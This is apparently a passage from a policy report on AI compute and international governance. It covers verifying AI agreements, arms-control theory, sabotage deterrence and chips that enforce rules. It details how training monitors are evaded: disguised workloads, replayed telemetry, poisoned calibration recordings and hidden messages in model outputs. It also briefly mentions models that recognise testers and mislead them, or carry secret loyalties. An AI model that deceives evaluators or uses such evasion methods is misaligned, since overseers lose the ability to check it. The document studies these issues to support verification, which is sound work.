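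The main obstacle to Europe gaining a larger share of compute is the supply of chips. Chip factories already run close to capacity, so Europe can gain share only if others receive less, and in the ambitious scenario most of the loss falls on the United States. Europe would have to persuade Washington to allow this, perhaps by using its position as the only source of the most advanced lithography machines. A large share of compute on European soil might discourage foreign governments from cutting Europe off, as the forecast suggests. But if American companies own the data centers, Europe can threaten to seize the buildings but can't replace the models or the next shipment of chips.

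Smaller countries would have to pool their resources. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. If every country outside the United States and China combined its compute, together they would have about 16 percent of the world's total in 2031 on current plans, slightly more than China. They are very unlikely to combine all of it, because some are rivals and their laws and alliances differ. A smaller group could still share a computing center and agree in advance how much each member may use in a crisis. Its members would still depend on foreign technology. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in one index cited by Woodward and Rogoyski have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

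### Limiting the leaders

A cap on the leaders' compute would help followers without requiring them to build as fast as the leaders. In the stable-gap example, a cap that halved the rate at which the leader turns income into hardware would cut the time the gap takes to halve from about 32 years to between 10 and 11. The same cap could apply to everyone, since only the leaders would be near it. It would also slow growth in the number of AI researchers the leaders could run, and self-reinforcing technology would come from those researchers.

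The leaders would have to accept the cap on chips, however, and each would want proof, perhaps from devices built into the hardware, that the other was not hiding any. A follower would also have reason to doubt the cap, because the leader could still improve its algorithms in secret. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a leader limited to a fixed number of chips could do eight times as much with them after two years. The cap would have to fall regularly to stay effective, and each reduction would require the leaders to switch off chips they had already paid for.

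## What rivals can learn about each other's AI

Rivals need some view of each other's AI, even if they never agree to cap their chips, because otherwise each has to guess how far ahead the others are. A power that guesses too low may be attacked before its defenses are ready, while one that guesses too high may strike first to stop a lead that doesn't exist.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a rival is secretly building AI that would give it a decisive advantage. Domination by the rival would do the government 100 units of harm, and a strike that was sure to destroy the project would do it 10. Striking is the better choice whenever the chance is above 10 percent, so the government strikes a rival that is probably innocent. If inspectors who would find such a project half the time find nothing, the chance falls only to about 11 percent, and striking is still the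 better choice. If inspectors who would find it nine times out of ten find nothing, the chance falls to about 2.4 percent, and the government does better not to strike.

If inspectors find a secret project, they confirm a suspicion and make a strike more likely. A follower that learns how far behind it is may want to attack while it still can. A leader that learns how weak a follower's defenses are may decide that an attack would succeed. This is one reason Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would tell AI systems less about one another. Visibility helps keep the peace most when it reveals something reassuring, such as a working defense or the absence of a secret project.

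### Why arms control is rare

Rivals could settle many of these doubts by letting inspectors in. They seldom do, even though arms races are expensive and both sides would gain from reaching the same settlement without one. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states hold back because inspections reveal more than whether they are cheating. Inspectors who check a base for banned missiles, for example, also learn how to attack the base. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating, but a state can prove that it isn't cheating by giving its rival enough access.

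In their model, one state might arm, and the other monitors it and can respond by going to war or arming itself. A deal must meet two requirements. Under the *transparency requirement*, monitors must be likely enough to catch cheating that it isn't worthwhile. Under the *security requirement*, the access given to monitors must not help the monitoring state so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal.

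Let *λ* be the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, *τ* the chance that monitors detect it in that period, and *k* its cost. Let *B* be the benefit of success compared with being punished, and *S* the value that a deal saves by avoiding conflict, which is also the most that the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. If one ignores the discounting of future gains, cheating doesn't pay when

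[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λB* − *k*.

The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, since the rival finds out when the arming succeeds or when monitors catch it earlier. Suppose *S* is 10, *B* is 40, *k* is 1 and *λ* is 20 percent. The right side is then 7, so monitors must have at least a 62.5 percent chance of detecting the arming. If arming gets slightly quicker, so that *λ* is 24 percent, they need a chance of about 82 percent.

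The security requirement sets an upper limit on monitoring. In the first example, the deal saves 10 units, and the arming state could gain 7 by throwing the inspectors out and arming openly. That leaves 3 units for the monitoring state. If what its inspectors learn would improve its prospects in a war by 5, no division of the savings satisfies both sides. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring is high enough for one side and low enough for the other. States can avoid this problem where spies and satellites alone reveal enough, because then neither side has to admit inspectors.

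Coe and Vaynman test this on three very different arms races. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing such work and protecting Saddam's life. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to organize his overthrow, so he had good reason to keep inspectors out. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

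Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, since a battleship takes years to build and spies could watch the shipyards. They failed to limit aircraft and armies. A factory that made civilian planes could switch to bombers, so France insisted on inspectors to watch Germany. Britain refused because inspectors would have exposed how low its military stocks had run, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France would then have seen that Britain's promise to defend it was worth little.

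The Cold War superpowers reached the SALT I agreement after satellites could count missiles in fixed silos. A similar proposal had failed in 1964, before satellites were good enough. Smaller missiles on mobile launchers could evade satellites, so the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible when the two sides finally settled on much narrower access, including a sensor at one missile plant that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the others.

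The missile treaty is the most persuasive of these examples, because the same two states negotiated over the same weapons twice and succeeded after they changed the inspections. But the Soviet Union had also changed leaders between the two negotiations. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, or on the American wish to stay ahead. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home have a strong case only because inspections really are dangerous. This is plausible, but hard to separate from the rival explanations.

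### AI as an object of inspection

Coe and Vaynman expect the two requirements to conflict most for things that are small, quick to produce, similar to civilian products and close to other secrets. AI has most of these features. The same chip can be used to train a banned model one week and serve customers the next, and its data center may also be used by an intelligence agency. Spying can also gain a rival more than it would with missiles, because a rival that copies a model's weights doesn't have to build the model. The conflict is smaller in other respects, because data centers are large and private companies run most of the American ones.

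In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a modest deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check, without limiting what either may build. Under this *reciprocal warning*, each side gives up little except the chance to surprise the other. The deal appeals to both as long as neither expects a small lead to last. A leader that expects a decisive advantage would refuse because the warning would help only its rival, so the best time to agree is before anyone knows who will lead.

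Better monitoring technology may not make agreement easier. Daley points out that software that can detect a banned training run could use the same records to infer how often a laboratory runs experiments or how fast a country can mobilize its chips. A rival could also store the records and analyze them years later with better AI. A state that fears this will hand over less data, and the remaining uncertainty gives opponents of the deal in the rival country a reason to demand more access. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven, though neither number came from seismologists. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections.

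Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspector who would report only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust that inspector, and they might not, because intelligence agents have worked within inspection teams before, in Iraq.

### Chips and data centers

The physical equipment is the easiest part of AI to observe. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably identify data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, by their cooling equipment. Smaller sites may escape notice. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 10,000 H100s would take just under ten months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a training run. Several such sites linked together could finish sooner.

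Business records show more than satellites about who owns chips, but less about where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. It identified the buildings that house them for only 15 percent, though it was looking only for large sites. Its wide-ranging estimates of smuggling into China also show how hard it is to count hidden chips.

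Tracking new chips from the factory is easier than searching for secret data centers. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that goes with them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many separate sites. Inspectors could start with simple methods, such as counting the chips in declared data centers and installing cameras to check that the chips stay there.

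Tracking does not find chips that disappeared before it began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, the search for hidden sites will fail before any other part of an agreement. If better algorithms keep halving that compute every eight months, a job that takes 10,000 chips today will take 1,250 in two years. A site of that size would be much too small for satellites to find reliably.

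### Whether the chips are training a model

A satellite image of a data center doesn't reveal whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work happened as declared, that it obeys the rules, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centers. A cheater will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so doing the other three well doesn't make up for it.

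Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways for rivals to learn about each other's AI. Three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. The human methods could start soon, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The technical methods need much more research to make them hard to evade. Several experiments in 2026 began to test the sensors.

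Training a model shows up in a chip's power use. After the chip processes a batch of data, it updates the model's weights. This update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so it draws power in a different pattern from the calculations around it. Chips that only run a model to answer questions never perform this step.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that tells training from other work using nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature and power draw, sampled once a second. Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, and the software was 98.2 percent accurate. They then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and improving the detector. Accuracy was between 43 and 87 percent against the hardest disguises that the detector had not seen.

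Even at 98.2 percent, the detector would raise many false alarms in a large data center, because it wrongly flagged about 3 percent of innocent work. If 100 of 100,000 chips were secretly being used for training, it would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 3,000 others. Inspectors could watch suspicious chips for longer, but that helps only if the same innocent work isn't flagged repeatedly. A worse problem is that the operator's own software reports the readings, so the operator could replay old ones unless the hardware prevented it.

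Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested a way to identify what a chip is doing without relying on its operator. They clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of other work. Their detector separated training, question answering and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen before. It also caught at least 99 percent of training under three of four disguises. In the fourth, the operator mixed large amounts of ordinary work with brief updates to a small part of the model, and detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent. Adding a rule that looks for the dip in power during an update raised detection to at least 98 percent.

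The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. At the upper end, a three-month training run would take almost ten months. Even a detector that a determined cheat can evade may therefore be useful, because in a close race the delay might make the cheat fall behind.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, describes a monitor that learns the electrical signature of permitted work and flags anything else, so inspectors don't have to foresee every way of disguising forbidden work. He tested it on 23.4 hours of current recorded from one H200 GPU running a small model. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the samples that contained training. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

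If every chip in a 100,000-chip data center had false alarms at that rate, inspectors would face more than 11,000 an hour. Kimpson did not test whether one probe could cover several chips, or how well the monitor would work at a company that serves many models. His monitor also depends on honest recordings of the permitted work. When he added 18 samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm level, the monitor missed one form of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and repeat them whenever the permitted work changed, which would show them a lot about how the company operates.

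### How much work the chips are doing

A rival that admits to training a model and declares its size could still hide extra work from someone reading its electricity meter. Every operation uses energy, but the amount depends on the numbers being multiplied, their format and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. Suppose each declared operation could take anywhere from two to three units of energy. A million of them could then take up to three million units, so an operator who performs them at two units each has a million units left for hidden work.

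In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to estimate how much hidden work a power reading can rule out. In the worst case, the reading cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the machine could do in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a simpler format that runs faster. One schedule they examined hides at least 41 percent. Under the tightest restrictions, with inspectors able to rerun the declared work, the limit falls to 5.9 percent. In a data center with 100,000 chips, that is still as much work as 5,900 chips can do. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the same researchers look for training in the electricity use of whole data centers, but only in simulated data.

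Another approach is to monitor the traffic between a data center and the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device that sits on every cable carrying that traffic and computes a *hash* of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data. Inspectors receive only the fingerprints. Later they pick some at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data in a secure facility that can rerun the work. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record.

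The design is attractive because it separates proof of compliance from the secrets around it, much as the sensor at the Soviet missile plant did. Optical splitters give each side a copy of what passes through the other's equipment, so neither has to trust a processor that the other built. But Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device, and it would make the results of hidden work harder to get out without stopping the work itself. Small variations in a model's answers can carry a secret message. By their worst-case estimate, a data center with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 million bits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

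Scher and Thiergart propose making large training runs impractical instead of trying to detect them. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups, of 128 for example, with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections to everything outside. The slow connections could carry text answers to customers but not the constant exchange of updates that training across many groups requires. Inspectors would need physical access and monitoring, but they wouldn't need to see the code. The method would suit a data center that serves customers but would be useless where the agreement allows large training runs.

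### Research and algorithms

New algorithms are much harder to observe than training runs. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The 5,900 chips' worth of work that a power meter might miss would be enough for hundreds of such experiments at once. But researchers need larger tests to learn which ideas still work in big models, so the last stage of their work is easier to observe than the first.

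Scher lists 28 ways to check on AI research. Many focus on the researchers, because only some tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable AI. Governments could offer whistleblowers asylum for their families and a share of any fines, as the American financial regulator does when it pays them 10 to 30 percent of what it collects. Inspectors could work inside laboratories full time, as they have in American nuclear power plants since 1978. An AI system could review a company's code and report only whether the code breaks the rules, but inspectors would need assurance that the company had submitted all of it.

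As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report a violation. Laboratories could accept much closer surveillance of AI researchers than of human ones, but AI researchers are also easy to copy and hide.

Coe and Vaynman's problem is most severe here. A Chinese inspector who understood Google's research well enough to rule out a secret advance could also bring its ideas back to China. Even a description can help a competitor, as OpenAI's announcement of o1 did. Openness about research would reduce how far followers lag behind the leader, which might help several powers survive, but the leader would refuse it for that reason.

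### Capability itself

Rivals mostly want to know what the other side's AI can do, and compute is only a rough guide to that. A developer with better algorithms gets a stronger model from the same chips. Daley adds that a model can gain abilities without a new training run if its developer lets it reason for longer. So two powers could have identical chips and declare identical training runs while one had much more capable AI.

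Anyone can test a model that is on sale or whose weights are public, as British and American government testers did with Kimi K3. But the leading laboratories have stronger models they have not released, such as the internal Claude model behind Anthropic's cryptography papers. Baker and colleagues warn that public tests also miss secret uses, such as cyberattacks, and that a dishonest developer might recognize the testers and give them misleading answers. Beijing would therefore underestimate American AI by an unknown amount if it judged only by public products.

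A company could let outsiders test an unreleased model. According to Scher and Thiergart, this would require proof that the testers had the real model, protection for both the model and the test questions, and tests that measure the right things. A hardware feature called confidential computing helps with the first two by letting two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. Baker and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. Current chips may not withstand attacks by a hostile state. Better hardware would not ensure that the tests measure the right things, because a test shows only what a model did on that occasion, which may be less than it can do.

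A review by the evaluation group METR shows how much can remain uncertain even when a company cooperates. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

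METR assessed what the models might do wrong, not how far ahead of rivals they were, so its review is only indirect evidence about measuring a lead. It is more directly relevant to oppression at home. A model's secret loyalty to a company's chief executive, like the one Cotra imagines, would not show up in electricity use or a count of chips, and even experts with inside access may be unable to rule it out. A foreign government would normally have less access than METR did. But the withheld examples changed METR's assessment, so access can correct a misleading public picture even when it provides far less than proof.

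### What is available now and what needs consent

Without anyone's permission, rivals can already locate large data centers, follow much of the chip trade, test public models and spy on one another. These methods should give them good warning of a very large construction project, but would not reliably reveal a lead of several months in unreleased models. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate that a few months can decide whether the rival that is behind survives.

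The next step needs political consent more than new technology. The United States and China could declare their chips, let inspectors count them and warn each other of large training runs. This would not be easy, but the risk to security looks fairly low, because satellites already show the biggest sites and a count of chips doesn't reveal a model's weights. There is also a precedent in Washington and Moscow telling each other where their nuclear bases were. The warnings would have to come early, because, as Daley notes, an alarm raised after a developer has trained and copied a model comes too late to prevent anything, whatever response the parties have agreed on.

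Reliable checks on what the chips are doing need more research. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware methods and finds that those most important for a treaty are the least developed. Tamper-resistant meters inside chips, for example, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so if work started now, they would be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Devices that inspectors can add to existing data centers could arrive sooner. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of theirs in a few months.

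American and Chinese engineers could test such devices together before their governments agree on any limits. As a precedent, Daley cites an international group of scientists who spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban treaty. AI is developing too fast to wait that long, but joint tests would at least give both governments the same figures for how much a sensor detects and how much information it leaks.

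Outsiders need a company's permission to examine its research and unreleased models, and no sensor can substitute for that access. Competing American companies may come to accept some examination by auditors, as the White House accord promises, because they share a government and courts that can punish an auditor who leaks. Beijing would have little reason to trust an auditor chosen and paid by an American company.

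## How shared rules could be enforced without a world government

Auditors and electricity meters can reveal that a power has broken a rule, but someone still has to deter violations. No court can force the United States or China to comply, so the powers would have to enforce any shared rule on one another. They could respond to a violation by abandoning the rule themselves, sabotaging the offender's AI, or cutting off its supplies. They could also agree in advance to use chips that block forbidden work.

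### Agreements that enforce themselves

The simplest penalty for cheating is to stop complying too. Suppose two powers agree to limit their AI development. Each gets a payoff of *R* in each month that both comply. A power that cheats while the other complies gets a larger payoff, *T*. Once the other side discovers the cheating, the deal collapses, both race, and each gets *P*, which is smaller than *R*. Let *δ* be the weight a power gives to next month compared with this one. If *δ* is 0.9, a benefit next month counts 90 percent as much as the same benefit now, and one in two months counts 81 percent as much.

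Complying forever is worth *R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *δ*). If the other side takes *k* months to discover the cheating, the cheater gets *T* for *k* months and *P* from then on, which is worth

[*T*(1 − *δ*ᵏ) + *δ*ᵏ*P*]/(1 − *δ*).

Complying is at least as good when *R* ≥ *T*(1 − *δ*ᵏ) + *δ*ᵏ*P*, or

*δ*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

If *T* is 5, *R* is 3 and *P* is 1, the right side is 2/4, or 0.5. With *δ* at 0.9, the left side is 0.53 after six months and 0.48 after seven, so the other party must catch the cheating within about six months. Complying is worth 30 in total, while cheating is worth 28.7 if it goes unnoticed for six months and 30.9 if unnoticed for seven.

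Neither power has to trust the other or obey a higher authority, but both have to care about the future. If *δ*, the weight a government gives next month relative to this one, falls to 0.8, the deadline for catching a cheater shrinks to three months. It grows to thirteen months if *δ* rises to 0.95. A government that expects to lose office soon, or expects superintelligence within a year, will give later months little weight.

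Permanent collapse is not a very believable threat, because both powers would want to revive the deal and a cheater might count on that. A temporary suspension can be enough to deter cheating. In the same example, if cheating is detected after three months, the cheater loses slightly more from a five-month suspension than it gained.

### When the cheater wins before anyone responds

This logic fails if cheating gives a decisive advantage before the other side discovers it, because a threat to resume the race can't deter a power that will already have won it. The cheater then gets *T* for a few months and *W*, the payoff from dominating, in every later month. Both are larger than *R*, so cheating is the better choice at every value of *δ*, however patient the cheater is.

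Even a modest chance of winning can make cheating worthwhile. Suppose *W* is 10 and the other side discovers the cheating after three months, which would normally be soon enough. Cheating is still worthwhile if the chance of having won by then is more than about 14 percent. If discovery takes only one month, the threshold rises to about 20 percent. An agreement therefore has to set its limits well below the capabilities that could decide the contest, so that a cheater is still far from reaching them when it is caught.

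Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach a more hopeful result with a model of a single decision to defect. They value the current balance of power at 1, winning the race at 1.5, and losing or catastrophe at 0. They assume a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Defecting first is worthwhile only if it gives a power more than a 74 percent chance of winning, since 1/(1.5 × 0.9) is 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection would keep the defector's chance of winning close to 50 percent.

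The result depends heavily on how much the powers want to win. The threshold falls to 56 percent if winning is worth 2 and to 37 percent if it is worth 3, which makes racing tempting even with a 50 percent chance of winning. The model also assumes that the two sides start evenly matched. With the original values, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would have no reason to sign.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) questions how much winning a race to superintelligence is worth. The usual argument for racing assumes that superintelligence could defeat any army. If so, losing control of it would be as dangerous as losing to a rival, and rivals might go to war to stop the project. Restraint by both sides (*R*) would then be better than winning the race (*T*), so neither side would gain by cheating, even in secret.

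Katzke and Futerman call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, because each side would race only because it feared the other would. Suppose a government values restraint at 5 if its rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races, and values racing at 3 against a restrained rival and 2 against a racing one. It should then hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. Inspections would mainly reassure each government that its rival is holding back. But a leader confident of controlling superintelligence will not see the choice this way, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

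### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A power that doubts it could catch up after a rival cheats might threaten to stop the rival's project directly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that sought dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centers and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The clearest red line would be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help.

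Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter rivals' dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, needs no treaty, and the means of sabotage already exist. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier data centers are too large and hot to hide underground easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's as precedents. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the threat of sabotage to push states toward inspections, since a government that fears an attack gains from showing that its project is harmless.

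Critics doubt that a state would know when to attack. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds the argument circular. States are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they can't tell whether a rival has crossed the line. AI also takes over research in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also considers reliable observation harder than the proposal acknowledges.

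Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague red lines often work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. This is a good answer to the complaint that the line is unclear, but not to the complaint that nobody could tell when it had been crossed. Very few people would know that a laboratory had stopped needing its human researchers, whereas everyone notices when a country's power grid fails.

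Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and that a developer can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier saved version. In war games, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept going at a slower pace.

That objection is serious if the aim is to prevent superintelligence, but less so if the aim is to preserve a balance. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a follower survives as long as its lag stays short enough. A follower that could set the leader back a month for every month the leader gained would therefore stay safe. But it would have to keep attacking, and if each attack had a 5 percent chance of starting a war, ten attacks would together have about a 40 percent chance.

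A country can also deter others from sabotaging its AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects become very hard to sabotage by other means, only the threat of missile strikes will be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

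Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation. That would be hard for a company that also has to keep criminals from stealing its models. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller notes that a state cannot maximize both protection to deter attackers and vulnerability to reassure them. MAIM describes quite well what frightened governments might do, but it is a poor system to rely on, because a false alarm could start the war it is supposed to prevent.

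### Inspectors and sanctions

A treaty would let the powers agree in advance on what to prohibit. *The Closing Window* describes one that bans training above a certain amount of compute, moves all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, and restricts research that would make the limit obsolete. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight similar proposals. Seven call for inspectors at data centers, four for switches that can disable chips, and four for an authority that must approve certain training runs beforehand. The last resort would be to cut power to the whole data center.

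This could work well against a company, or against a small state under pressure. But in the United States or China, the host government controls the building and can expel the inspectors. The other members would then have to punish a major power from outside.

The best means of enforcement short of force is probably cutting off the supply of chips, which depends on a handful of companies. A boycott by these companies would hurt a violator slowly, because the chips it already had would keep working. Suppose its stock of chips would otherwise have tripled in a year. Six months after supplies stopped completely, it would still have as much compute as when it broke the rule, which is 58 percent of what it would have had without the boycott. Such sanctions therefore work better against a slow violation than a sudden one.

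Chip sanctions work much better against China than against the United States, which has great influence over the suppliers. China could retaliate by withholding rare-earth metals, whose processing it dominates, but it would still have reason to see a treaty backed by these sanctions as enforceable only against China.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think inspections like those the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out at nuclear facilities would not suit AI. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the rest of the country's armed forces. An AI inspector would learn too much about them, because civilian and military AI are so similar and so widely used. Coe and Vaynman describe the same trade-off for arms control in general.

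Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for example by requiring separate hardware or technical markers. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep their access to markets. The cartel could punish a company by shutting it out, but it would have much less power over a government. It would make later limits on military AI easier to check, but would not impose any itself. Because it would set standards for everyone, the cartel could also use them to keep newcomers out.

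### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that any treaty would make matters worse, because they expect China to sign one in order to cheat. American companies would have to obey the treaty as law, while the Communist Party would decide whether Chinese companies did. Because China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, it would also gain from slowing everyone down.

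Dodge and Hochberg cite the Versailles Treaty, whose members knew that Germany was violating it and did little, and the Soviet Union's poor record of complying with arms agreements. They consider AI almost impossible to verify, since the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument. They want the United States to move as quickly as possible while denying China chips, software, cloud access and expertise.

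The Versailles example supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn from it. The treaty's members knew about the violations but lacked the will to act, which suggests choosing penalties that serve the punisher's own interests. Resuming one's own AI development would do that, unlike invading Germany. The objection about verification is strong against limits on how people use AI, but weaker against limits on very large data centers, which satellites can see.

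Denial has limits too. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control over key supplies has a half-life of five to ten years. More fundamentally, their policy does nothing to restrain the United States. Americans who trust their government may consider this an advantage, but everyone else would depend on Washington's goodwill.

### Chips that refuse forbidden work

If governments are unwilling to punish one another for breaking shared rules, perhaps AI chips could be built to prevent violations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can read everything going into and out of the chip. The second processor could confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed limit without revealing the run's exact size. It could also enforce rules, such as preventing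 the chips from starting a large training run until several states approve it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and might destroy the chip.

In the version that Aarne and Petrie consider most workable, a few major states or blocs act as approvers. The rules are part of each chip's software, and new rules need every approver's signature. The software expires after about three months, and a chip stops working if its software is not current. This addresses the case in which self-enforcing agreements fail because a cheater could quickly gain a decisive advantage. Under this system the cheater cannot do so, since the chips will not run computations that break the rules.

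Because the rules expire, everyone's chips stop if the approvers cannot agree on new ones, so any approver could extort the others by refusing to sign. The approvers could let a majority extend the old rules, but then two of three could threaten the third. If one signature is enough for an extension, an approver can publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly keeping its own chips on the looser ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest technical remedies, such as having chips prove which version they run, but nobody can check chips that have supposedly gone missing.

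A state might also tamper with the chips during manufacture. If inspectors took apart one in every thousand finished devices, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. But a thief may need only one compromised device to extract a powerful model, and inspectors would have a 0.1 percent chance of finding it.

If chips enforced the rules themselves, the worst failure would be one state learning to lift the restrictions on its own chips while everyone else's stayed restricted. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement would probably be more stable if the chips only reported violations, because the betrayed side could respond immediately with its own unrestricted chips. Chips that enforce the rules would be safer mainly if a cheater could do decisive harm within hours, which Aarne and Petrie do not currently find very plausible.

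The same hardware could also help followers without punishing anyone. A leader could put its model on another state's sealed chips, letting that state use it privately but not copy it or remove its safeguards. The leader could not later take the model back, whereas allies lost access to American models overnight in June 2026. Aarne and Petrie expect followers to seek guarantees like this early, while they still have enough military and economic leverage to get them. None of this will be available soon. Ansari estimates that even tamper-resistant meters inside chips would not be common until the early 2030s.

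### One project with several governments

Several governments could avoid policing one another's projects by building the most advanced AI together. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that its publisher, Forethought, calls work in progress, considers who should build the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work). If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project that built it might be able to disarm other states and stop them from building their own. That project would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned one.

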